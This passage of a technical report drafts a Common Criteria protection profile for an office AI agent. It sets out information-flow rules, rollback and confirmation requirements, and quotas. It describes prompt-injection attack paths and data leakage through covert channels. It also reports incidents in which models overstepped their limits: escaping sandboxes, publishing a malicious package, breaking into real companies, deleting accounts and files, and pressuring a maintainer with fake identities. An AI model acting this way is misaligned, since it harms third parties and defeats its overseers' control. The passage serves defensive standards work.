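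>
> O.TOOLS: The runtime shall check every tool call against rules that the model cannot change.
>
> OE.READERS: The company's file server shall correctly report who may read each file.

The catalog in Part 2 of the standard has suitable components for most of the requirements against planted instructions. FDP_ITC covers data that enters the product, and FDP_ETC covers data that leaves it. FDP_ACC and FDP_ACF control access to objects such as files and tools. FDP_IFC defines which information flows a policy covers, and FDP_IFF contains the rules for those flows.

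The table shows how the planted instruction moves through a simple runtime in which one model both reads and plans, assuming the model obeys the hidden lines at every step.

| Step | Component | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The runtime imports the supplier's message | FDP_ITC.1 | The runtime labels the text untrusted, with the employee and the supplier as readers |
| The model reads the hidden lines and follows them | None | The attack continues |
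| The model requests the salary file | FDP_ACC.2, FDP_ACF.1 | The mediator allows this, because the employee may read the file |
| The runtime imports the file | FDP_ITC.2 | The runtime takes the list of readers from the file server |
| The model drafts a message | FDP_IFF.1 | The runtime labels the draft untrusted and readable only by the employee |
| The model requests to send it to an outside address | FDP_IFC.2, FDP_IFF.1 | The mediator refuses |
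| The runtime logs the refusal | FAU_GEN.1 | An investigator can find the attempt later |

Of the two import components, FDP_ITC.1 requires the runtime to ignore any security attributes that arrive with the data, so labelling a message as trusted has no effect. FDP_ITC.2 requires the runtime to use those attributes, which suits the file server, but it depends on a trusted connection and on both sides interpreting the attributes in the same way.

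CCMB's minimal level of auditing for FDP_IFF.1 covers only decisions to permit a flow, so it would not require a log entry for the refused message. The profile should therefore specify at least the basic level, which covers all decisions.

The central requirement could read as follows. Italics mark where the profile fills in blanks or refines the catalog's wording.

> **FDP_IFF.1/AGENT Simple security attributes**
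>
> **FDP_IFF.1.1** The TSF shall enforce the *agent message policy* based on the following types of subject and information security attributes: *for each tool call that sends a message, its recipients and whether the model that chose it had received untrusted data; for each piece of data, its source label and its permitted readers.*
>
> **FDP_IFF.1.2** The TSF shall permit an information flow *to a recipient through such a tool call* if the following rules hold: *(a) the model that chose the call had received no untrusted data; (b) each recipient's address came from a trusted source; and (c) each recipient outside the company is a permitted reader of all data in the message.*
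>
> **FDP_IFF.1.3** The TSF shall enforce the *rule that derived data is untrusted if any of its sources is untrusted, and has only the readers that all its sources share.*
>
> **FDP_IFF.1.4** The TSF shall explicitly authorize *such a* flow based on the following rules: *the user has approved this exact message in a prompt that the TSF displayed, with its full content and all recipients.*
>
> **FDP_IFF.1.5** The TSF shall explicitly deny *such a* flow based on the following rules: *the message contains a credential that the runtime holds, or any data in it lacks a label.*

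The attempted message fails rules (a), (b) and (c). Rule (c) would block it even if the outside address were the supplier's own, because the supplier is not allowed to read the salary file. These rules are stricter than the policy of Kolluri and colleagues, which allows data to leave if either the decision to send it was trusted or all recipients are allowed to read it. They lead to more approval prompts, but they also cover a trusted decision to send a reply whose text an attacker has influenced.

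The component depends on FDP_IFC.1, which defines the policy's scope, and FMT_MSA.3, which sets the initial labels. FDP_IFC.2, the stronger form of FDP_IFC.1, extends the scope to every flow to and from the subjects in the product. The initial labels should mark data as untrusted and readable only by the current user, except for text the employee types, which may go to anyone the employee names. A similar rule under FDP_ACF.1 should cover actions that send no message, such as deleting a file or saving a note to memory.

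In the simple runtime, the same rules would restrict the employee's real task. Once the model had read the supplier's message, it would need approval to edit the project plan or write to the team. A runtime built like CaMeL avoids this because the privileged model chooses both actions before the runtime opens the message.

Labels must also stay attached to data when it is stored. If the agent writes the supplier's date into the project plan without its label, it will treat the date as trusted when it later reads the plan. FDP_ETC.2 requires the runtime to export data together with its security attributes. An ordinary file server probably has nowhere to store such a label, so the runtime may have to keep its own register of affected files.

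### Where the catalog has no suitable component

Authors may define an extended component when the catalog lacks what they need. The commitment to a plan is one such case. An access rule under FDP_ACF.1 decides about one operation at a time, but nothing in the catalog requires a product to settle its list of operations in advance. An extended component could fill the gap:

> **FDP_PLN_EXT.1.1** The TSF shall fix the permitted tool calls for a task before it supplies untrusted data to any model.
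>
> **FDP_PLN_EXT.1.2** The TSF shall refuse any other tool call during the task unless the user approves it.

With this requirement, the attack on the salary file would end at the third row of the table, before the runtime opened the file.

Rules about the order and completion of actions are harder to express. CaMeL's policies also look at one call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that converts the agent's program into a finite set of states and checks it against rules in temporal logic before anything runs. One rule requires the agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens:

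always (ticket opened ⇒ eventually (ticket resolved or escalated))

The researchers wrote seven unsafe plans for an agent that handles security alerts. The added step caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The comparison favors the added step because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL was not built to express. It still shows that a mediator can miss an attack that makes the agent skip an action, because there is no forbidden call to refuse.

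The catalog also has no component that requires a model to ignore planted instructions. A profile could define one that sets a maximum attack success rate, but the model would then be part of the TSF, and the profile would have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the setting. Published rates vary so much with these choices that a first profile should leave the requirement out.

### Four agents without flow rules

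Current agents can be far from meeting these requirements. Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, mostly with the recommended default settings. They reset each agent's virtual machine to the same state before every test and used a kernel-level monitor to see what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three trials.

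| Agent | Successful attacks | Applicable attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 16 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 12 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 15 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. One extracted data from another user's session, and the other made the agent send messages to people it was not authorized to contact. A rule like FDP_IFF.1/AGENT addresses both if the runtime labels each session's data with who may read it.

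The attackers in this study either had permission to chat with the agent or had written an add-on that the agent installed. The results therefore show what happens after an attacker gains influence over the model, not how often hidden text in an email would succeed. The choice of model made little difference. When the researchers repeated the tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed different wording.

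### The cost in completed tasks

Flow rules also block legitimate work. Kolluri and colleagues report that earlier designs of this type reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 percent. Nikolaou and colleagues tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks without attacks, and CaMeL completed 49. In 22 of the failed tasks, the model wrote a program that did not do what the user wanted. In at least 17 others, the policies blocked a harmless plan. Nikolaou and colleagues did not run the same model without CaMeL, so these results do not show how many of the failures CaMeL's design caused.

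Tasks that depend on what the agent reads along the way suffer most. For example, an agent cannot follow the setup instructions in a file if it must complete its plan before opening the file. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defenses, found that most cannot support such tasks. FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planning model open a variable when it has to, but the model's later actions then count as untrusted and may need approval.

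Flow rules compare better with an agent that asks before every consequential action, as many products do. Using o3-mini on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed across all completed tasks. An agent that always asked needed 48.2 on average, one with basic labels needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Without any approvals, the agent that always asked could complete 24.3 percent of tasks, and FIDES could complete 50.1 percent. Prudentia, their own design, reached 59.1 percent by telling the planning model about the rules so that it could plan around them. By late 2026 o3-mini is an old model, so the relative differences are more informative than the completion rates.

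Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. A harmless email listing ten jobs then needs one prompt instead of ten. But if the user endorses a document without noticing instructions hidden in it, those instructions become trusted too.

Systems with several agents may lose some further performance. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports on a version of CaMeL for agents that pass work to one another. No attacks succeeded on one benchmark, but on another, task success was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent had its own safeguards.

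### Attacks that remain

Published results of zero successful attacks depend on the threat model. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person will refuse every harmful call that the runtime presents for approval. People who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, and an attacker may be able to make a harmful message look routine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even a vigilant user could miss data hidden in non-printing characters. A profile cannot require the employee to pay attention, but it can require the runtime to remove or display these characters.

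CaMeL and Prudentia also treat tools as trusted, so neither addresses instructions planted in a tool's description. T.INJECTION includes that case, so the profile should either treat the descriptions of add-on tools as untrusted imports or require an administrator to approve each description and every later change to it.

The mediator also cannot recognize false content, so planted instructions can still distort documents that a model writes. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured this for compliance documents and found average attack success rates from 10.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 89.7 percent for a small open model. For Sonnet 5, attempts to extract data succeeded only 2 percent of the time, so its average must come largely from other kinds of attack.

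Small amounts of data can leak through permitted values. Suppose the agent confirms a delivery date to the supplier, and the quarantined model that produces the date has also processed the salary file. A date within one year can carry about 8.5 bits (log₂ 365), so two dates could encode a five-digit salary, which needs 16.6 bits. Rule (c), strictly applied, would block these replies because the dates derive partly from the salary file, but a user who saw only two plausible dates would probably approve them.

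CC calls such channels illicit information flows. FDP_IFF.3 limits their capacity, and FDP_IFF.5 requires that none exist. Hardly any agent could meet FDP_IFF.5, because even the choice between replying and staying silent can reveal something. A first profile could use FDP_IFF.4, which requires the product to prevent the channels named in the profile and limit the capacity of others. Hidden characters and automatic image downloads would be sensible channels to prevent.

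### What the certificate could claim

An evaluation could support a claim such as "The runtime sends no message to an outside recipient who may not read the data in it, unless the user approves that message." Evaluators could test this without having to fool a model, by replacing the model with a script that requests every kind of forbidden message and checking that the mediator refuses each one. They would also have to check the labels on every route into the runtime, including attachments, stored memory and add-ons, because the mediator will permit a harmful message if the data in it has the wrong label.

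The claim "The agent resists prompt injection" would need far more qualification, including the model version, the setting, the attacks and the number of attempts. A new attack could also make any measured resistance figure obsolete while the certificate was still valid. A vendor can publish such a figure with a date and a description of the test, but should keep it separate from the certified requirements.

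Vendors should also not advertise a certified flow rule as general protection against prompt injection. With FDP_IFF.1/AGENT fully enforced, the hidden lines could not make the agent send the salary file to an outsider without the employee's approval, but they could still make it put the wrong delivery date in the project plan.

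## Requirements against mistakes by users and administrators

Rules against planted instructions do little to prevent a deletion when an employee names the wrong folder by mistake. The instruction comes from a trusted person who has the right to delete the folder, and no data goes to an outsider. T.USER_ERROR, the draft threat covering honest mistakes, therefore needs its own requirements. Existing profiles offer few requirements to copy, because they mostly assume that such mistakes do not happen.

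### The users that profiles assume

NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) covers ordinary programs such as office suites. All four of its threats involve attackers. Mistakes come up only in the assumptions, one of which is that the administrator "is not careless, willfully negligent or hostile". The assumption about users rules out willful negligence but not carelessness, though the profile also assumes that users comply with the company's security policy.

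This assumption is tolerable for a text editor, where a careless user mostly damages the open document. For the office agent, it would exclude much of what goes wrong. An administrator who gives the agent write access to every shared folder to save time is careless. An employee who has the agent delete the wrong contracts may be breaking the company's record-keeping policy. The profile also requires exact conformance and contains no requirement for an undo function, so a vendor could not claim one.

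An agent profile could keep the assumption of good faith and drop the assumption of competence:

> A.GOOD_FAITH: Users and administrators do not intend to harm the company or its data.

The protection profile should include a note that users and administrators may word instructions badly, grant too much access, or approve actions without reading the confirmation prompt. Each mistake needs a different requirement.

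### Permissions granted too widely

FMT_MSA.3 ("static attribute initialization") requires the profile's author to choose restrictive or permissive defaults and to name the roles that may override them for new objects. An agent profile should choose restrictive defaults and let only administrators override them. A newly installed office agent could then read its user's mail but not change any shared folder, and it would have no access to new folders by default.

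Traficom's *Cybersecurity of AI agents* (2026), guidance from a Finnish government agency, recommends setting an agent's autonomy according to the difficulty of the task and the damage an error would cause. The defaults for reading can therefore be looser than those for deleting.

Default settings do not protect users who have changed them, and many users change them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for the company's programming agent. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt. Many of these rules allowed a script interpreter, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

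Two other components in the CC catalog can limit such changes. FMT_MSA.2 requires the product to accept only secure values for its settings, and the profile could define write access to all folders as insecure. FMT_SAE.1 lets permissions expire, so access granted for one afternoon's cleanup ends that evening. But administrators who have to keep renewing permissions will tend to pick the longest period available.

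### Instructions the user did not mean

Suppose an employee wants to delete a folder of old drafts but types "Supplier contracts" by mistake. An undo function lets her restore the folder after she notices the mistake. Restrictive defaults will not prevent the mistake if she needs the right to delete folders for her job, and a confirmation prompt may not prevent it either, because it repeats the name she has just typed.

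The catalog's rollback family has two components. FDP_ROL.1 covers the operations that the author lists, and FDP_ROL.2 covers all operations on the listed objects. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, provide a reason to prefer the second. They studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the 207 reports with actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44 percent involved writing to files, often overwriting them, and 39 percent involved deletion. An undo function for deletions alone would miss the most common kind of damage. The requirement could read:

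> **FDP_ROL.2.1/AGENT** The TSF shall enforce the *agent access policy* to permit the rollback of all the *agent's* operations on *files, calendar entries and stored memory*.
>
> **FDP_ROL.2.2/AGENT** The TSF shall permit operations to be rolled back within *30 days of each operation*.

The need for it seems large. In 40 percent of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the data was recoverable, some or all of it was permanently lost. Public reports probably overstate that share, since people rarely write about a file they restored in a minute. The researchers also left out cases in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action, so the clearest examples of mistaken instructions are missing. The 30-day limit is a judgment, but some such period is necessary because about one in ten users discovered the harm later, although most noticed it at once.

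Zhong and colleagues also built a working example, a file system called YoloFS. It stores an agent's changes separately and leaves the real files unchanged until the user reviews and accepts the changes. The agent cannot accept its own changes. This separation matters because an agent can delete an ordinary version history, such as the one the programming tool Git keeps in a project folder. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents that could inspect the effects of their commands undid the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

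Shared files make this harder for the office agent. If the runtime holds back an edit to the project plan, colleagues won't see the new delivery date until the employee accepts the edit. If the runtime saves the edit immediately and keeps the old version, a rollback a week later could erase what colleagues have written since. The profile could require the runtime to restore the old version as a separate copy if anyone else has edited the file in the meantime.

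Some actions cannot be undone. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if the runtime can restore the earlier state by itself from a recent snapshot. Under this definition, sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file on a remote server that the runtime does not control. The office agent would therefore have to save its own copy of the folder before deleting it, or treat the deletion as irreversible and ask first.

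### Approval without reading

The catalog has no component for the content of a confirmation prompt. NIAP's profile offers a precedent, an extended component on user consent before an application transmits personal information. An agent profile could define a similar one:

> **FDP_CNF_EXT.1.1** Before an action that it cannot roll back, the TSF shall show the user which objects the action will affect, who will receive any data, and what the user cannot undo.\
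> **FDP_CNF_EXT.1.2** The TSF shall derive this description from the action itself and not from text written by the model.\
> **FDP_CNF_EXT.1.3** If the user refuses or does not answer within *ten minutes*, the TSF shall refuse the action and any other tool call with the same effect during the task.

Current prompts often do not meet the first element. In 31 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues blame prompts that displayed a command instead of its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A useful prompt for the office agent might read, "Permanently delete 'Supplier contracts': 212 files, 9 changed this week, no other copy." *Let the Agent Do It?*, an October 2026 study of software practitioners, also suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone. The third element is based on the same study's description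 of how agents look for another way to proceed after a refusal.

The mediator has to enforce the confirmation, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask for it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop.

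### How well people review an agent's actions

Users approve nearly all of the permission requests that agents make. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97 percent. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so these rates do not prove that users were careless.

A better test is to plant a harmful request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also used the result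 to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the sample is large, and the decline within sessions fits habits that practitioners describe in *Let the Agent Do It?*, such as clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure.

Yan's experiment is closer to the office agent. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised a simulated agent that handled email, files and payments. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group judged every action and let about 40 percent of these seven through. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions, and about 46 percent of the seven went through. A third group first wrote standing rules for categories such as spending and deleting, and about 60 percent went through.

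The third group's result is surprising because these participants saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18. They had mostly chosen "ask" as their rule and then approved the action when prompted. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore not be enough to make them read the remaining ones.

The two experiments differ in how often harm occurred and how the prompts described it. Yan's participants saw many unwanted actions described in plain language, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among dozens. Office users would probably see plain-language prompts but also go long stretches with nothing wrong, so neither catch rate applies directly to them.

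Reviewers of finished work may also become more lenient. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points for GitHub's Copilot and 3.8 points for Devin, another coding agent, but hardly changed for two others. The study attributes some of the rise to the reviewers, because the same people became more lenient toward several agents. Better code could also explain part of it.

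*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience does not simply make people careless. Users also seem to pay more attention to plans, since they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but 3 percent of its permission requests. Some may have disliked the approach, but they evidently read the plan. A runtime that fixes its tool calls in advance could therefore ask for one approval of the whole plan, and then ask again only before an irreversible action.

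Automated review did much better in Anthropic's experiment, where it blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorized, it missed 17 percent. Vendors have good reason to add such a check, but the check, like other model-based defenses, cannot serve as the certified control. The profile should rely on rollback where possible and keep confirmation for the remaining actions, even though users will miss many of the harmful ones.

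### Two incidents

In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user of the programming agent Cursor switched off its delete protection so that it could clean up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

The user made the loss possible by switching off the delete protection, which was a permission error, but did not ask for the deletion. The model chose what to delete. A replay test might show how readily the model repeats the deletion. An expiring permission would have helped if the protection had come back on before the deletion. Rollback would have limited the loss in either case, provided the user could not switch it off along with the delete protection. A confirmation prompt would have been less dependable, because this user had already chosen convenience over a safeguard.

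The second incident comes from Anthropic's internal log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and deleted those whose names matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The user's mistake here was not specifying the scope. Under the default rule for ambiguous instructions, the model bears most of the responsibility, because the user never named the remote branches. Anthropic also attributes the incident to an overeager model. A confirmation prompt listing the remote branches would probably have prevented the loss, since the user would have seen that the list was wrong. Rollback would have worked only if the runtime had first saved copies of the branches, because they were on a server outside the runtime's control.

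### Guidance that administrators cannot follow

Common Criteria relies on manuals to get administrators from a newly delivered product to the evaluated configuration. Patel describes three ways in which this fails:

- The instructions are wrong. Steps are missing or out of order, or the manual refers to a menu that the vendor renamed two versions ago. Evaluators sometimes end up resetting the device to its factory settings, even though they have the security target and test plan in front of them.
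- The settings do not last. An administrator configures the product correctly, but the manual omits the step that saves a setting permanently, and the next restart removes it without any visible sign.
- Nobody reads the right document. The certified settings are often in a separate Common Criteria supplement, and administrators can run a certified product for years without knowing that it exists.

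Patel blames the way vendors produce these documents. Technical writers or consultants often work from specifications, and nobody tries the procedure on a new device before the evaluation. The office agent could fail in each of these ways. For example, if a restart restored an old rule that let the agent write to every folder, the agent would keep working normally, so the administrator would have no reason to check.

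These failures weaken the assumption of a careful administrator, because even a careful administrator cannot follow a supplement she has never seen. They also strengthen the case for restrictive defaults. If the office agent arrives in its evaluated configuration, the administrator needs the manual only to loosen a setting, and if she misses a page, the agent will be too limited rather than too powerful.

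Patel recommends a command that reports whether the product is in its evaluated configuration. An agent profile should require one that also lists every permission broader than the default. The command would also show later changes from the certified settings.

### Testing with scripts and with people

Evaluators can test most of these requirements without a model or a user. To test the defaults, they install the runtime following only the manual, use a script to request every kind of tool call, and check which calls the mediator allows. They then restart the runtime and repeat the test. To test rollback, they use the script to overwrite, rename, move and delete files, then compare the restored files with the originals. They should also edit a file as another user before restoring it, try to delete the saved copies through the agent, and attempt a rollback after the time limit has passed.

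To test confirmation, the evaluators compare each prompt with what actually changes on the server. They refuse a deletion and then request the same effect in another way, such as by overwriting the file with an empty one. They also leave a prompt unanswered to see whether the runtime refuses the action. These tests resemble existing laboratory work.

Testing whether people notice a harmful action requires human subjects. Anthropic's experiment is a suitable model because the company changed only the text of the prompt and no dangerous command ran. A laboratory could give participants an hour of ordinary office tasks and replace one prompt near the end with one for a harmful action. Each participant should receive only one harmful prompt, since anyone who catches it will be more alert afterwards.

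This design needs many participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new prompt raises the catch rate from 14 to 28 percent, a study would need about 130 participants for each version of the prompt. At an assumed $50 each, 260 participants would cost $13,000, and 30 days of evaluators' time at an assumed $1,500 a day would add $45,000. The total of $58,000 would add substantially to the cost of an evaluation, and the vendor might have to pay it again after redesigning the prompt.

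A human study is also hard to turn into a pass or fail verdict. Two laboratories that recruit different people may measure different catch rates for the same product, and nobody has established what rate would be good enough. Cost matters too, since in AppSW-iTC's *collaborative PP-Module for Agent Applications* (2022), the working group already doubts that makers of consumer apps could bear the usual cost and duration of an evaluation.

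The working group that writes the profile could save money by running the study once, comparing several prompt designs and prescribing the best one. Laboratories would then check only that a product's prompts follow the prescribed design. Testing a manual takes far fewer people. Five administrators who have never seen the product could each spend a day setting it up from the manual, and the status command would show how many reached the evaluated configuration.

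## Requirements against the model's own misaligned behavior

Suppose the supplier never confirmed a delivery date, so the office agent cannot complete its task honestly. It could report this and stop. It could also search a colleague's mailbox, log in to the supplier's order system with a password from an old file, or make up a date. If no message contained planted instructions and the employee's request was clear, the last three actions belong under T.MISALIGNED, the draft threat that covers harmful tool calls by the model itself.

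### A threat agent inside the product

Unlike an outside attacker, who has to break in first, the model is already inside the system with the employee's access rights. It receives a description of every tool, and each refusal from the mediator gives it information about the rules. It may make thousands of calls a day, and the vendor cannot lock it out without disabling the agent.

The closest human equivalent of a misaligned model is a malicious employee. CC profiles usually assume that administrators act in good faith, and they rely on access control and logs for ordinary users. Logs can deter an employee who fears dismissal, but nobody can count on them to deter a model, so their main use here is to help people find and repair the damage.

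Under CC, evaluators look for flaws in a component, the vendor fixes them, and the evaluators confirm the fixes. This works for a buffer overflow, where a programmer can find the faulty line, but a model's developer can only retrain the model and measure its behavior again. Unlike an ordinary faulty component, a model that meets an obstacle may also look for another way to finish its task. The profile should therefore restrict the model as it would an untrusted insider.

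### Four incidents in cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve hidden text. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems they could attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the released products' safeguards against hacking.

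The statement about internet access was wrong. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the exercises, left the machines connected, and neither company noticed. In seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work, models attacked outsiders.

Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. A document in its exercise told a fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It needed an email address to register and thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. It then found a free email provider that PyPI accepted. PyPI removed the package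 in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of those systems leaked a security company's credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the internet around it was simulated.

In four other runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the hidden text and came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and, in the run Anthropic analyzed most closely, deleted a user's account. It described the users as real in its reasoning, but treated the company as part of the exercise.

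An internal research model lost its target when the exercise shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized the company as real. Stopping was probably luck, because when Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of cases.

In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because of another misconfiguration. The model tried to quit seven more times during the run. In the meantime, it broke into a third party's machine and read someone's personal information.

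### Why Anthropic called the behavior misaligned

On July 30, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it was arguably reasonable for the models to treat what they found as simulated. By September, the company had changed its mind, and it now faults the models for biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and for recklessness in pursuit of the task.

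Several experiments support this. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each tool result from the incident on its own, they judged 79 percent of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only 1 percent that way in its reasoning. The researchers also reran the moment when it committed to the upload, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then noted that its target might be real in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it continued just as often. Only an unambiguous line saying the host was on the public internet stopped the upload every time. In 22 percent of those reruns, the model still looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

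Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence. A notice that access was not permitted cut its rate of action against the site from about 69 percent to 23 percent, and most of the remaining actions were reads. Proof that the company was real made no difference to the rate.

Anthropic found no sign in these four incidents that a model pursued goals beyond its task, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it did. The models were misaligned in a narrower sense, because they pursued an assigned task past limits they had good reason to recognize.

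### How much was the operators' fault

Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been sealed off from the internet as intended. But the operators' mistake does not explain why models behaved so differently in the same situation. When the researchers replayed Mythos 5's decision to upload the package, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of samples, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back. But on the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back. Each replay covered a single turn and began with another model's actions, so the results are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of how the models rank.

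A British case further separates the two causes. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

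AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, a faulty prompt gave the model the impression that no permitted solution existed, and the exercise had no real-time monitoring. But in other runs, the model had the instructions it needed and still acted outside the permitted scope.

Under the profile's attribution rules, an investigator would record both causes in most of these incidents. Sealing the network would fix the operators' error, but the same model could still overstep in another product.

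### Tests without an attacker

Both organizations then built simulations to measure how common the behavior is. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, and the researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic counted a wider range of severe actions in its own exercises, including faking an identity. It also gave models software, data and operations tasks that they could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the sealed area in which they were supposed to work.

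| Model | Delivered malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise (Anthropic) | Tried to leave the sandbox in other technical work (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% | 0% |

The first two columns probably differ so much for the newer models because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated auditor that tried to provoke such actions. The problem also occurs in some of OpenAI's models. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code in 32 percent of the British runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 percent, while GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did.

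The sandbox test is the most relevant to an office agent because its tasks did not involve hacking. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to attempt an escape, but the older Sonnet 4.6 has a higher rate in Anthropic's own figures, at 70 percent.

Järviniemi and colleagues also compared what models do with what they say when asked. They rewrote Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, the model then usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked in every sample when it resumed the task. It attacked in 3 of 25 samples even after the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

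Anthropic had seen milder cases, which it described in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. One card describes Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs. Another describes Fable 5 justifying price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still reports some biased reasoning, but at a much lower rate.

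None of these results measures how often an office agent would misbehave. The tests were designed to be hard or impossible, most included an instruction to hack something, and Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But even a low rate would matter. If an agent misbehaved in one task out of 10,000, a company that gave it 1,000 tasks a day would have an incident about every ten days.

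### Permissions for a single task

The extended component FDP_PLN_EXT, which fixes the tool calls before the agent reads outside text, offers little protection here because the model writes the plan. The limits have to come from a person. An administrator could define types of task with their own permissions, and the employee would select one:

> **FDP_ACF.1.2/TASK** The TSF shall enforce the following rules to determine ...

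A task type called "Report a delivery date" might allow the agent to read the employee's own mail, edit the project plan and write to the team. The agent could not delete files, open a colleague's mailbox or log in to the supplier's order system, even if it found a working password.

A written statement of scope is much weaker than a rule in the mediator because, unlike the rule, it loses effect as the model takes more turns. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped in 90 percent of reruns if the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40 percent if it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

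Employees may undermine task types by choosing the broadest one to avoid refusals. The profile could require the runtime to offer the narrowest type by default and forbid any type that includes all the user's rights.

### Quotas

FRU_RSA.1 ("maximum quotas") is in the catalog mainly to stop one user or program from exhausting a shared resource. It can also limit how much a model does before a person looks at the result:

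> **FRU_RSA.1.1/AGENT** The TSF shall enforce maximum quotas of the following resources: *60 tool calls, five outgoing messages and ten changed or deleted files* that *subjects acting for one task* can use *over a specified period of time, namely the duration of the task*.

Two of the incidents ended because of a limit of this kind. Mythos 5's session timed out while it was preparing another malicious package, and the early Opus 4.6 used up its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to process. In the three transcripts that Anthropic analyzed in depth, the malicious upload and the break-ins came after roughly 1,400, 770 and 1,800 actions, so a limit of 500 would have ended all three runs first. It would also have cut off much legitimate work, since hacking exercises are long. Office tasks usually need far fewer actions, so their quota can be tighter.

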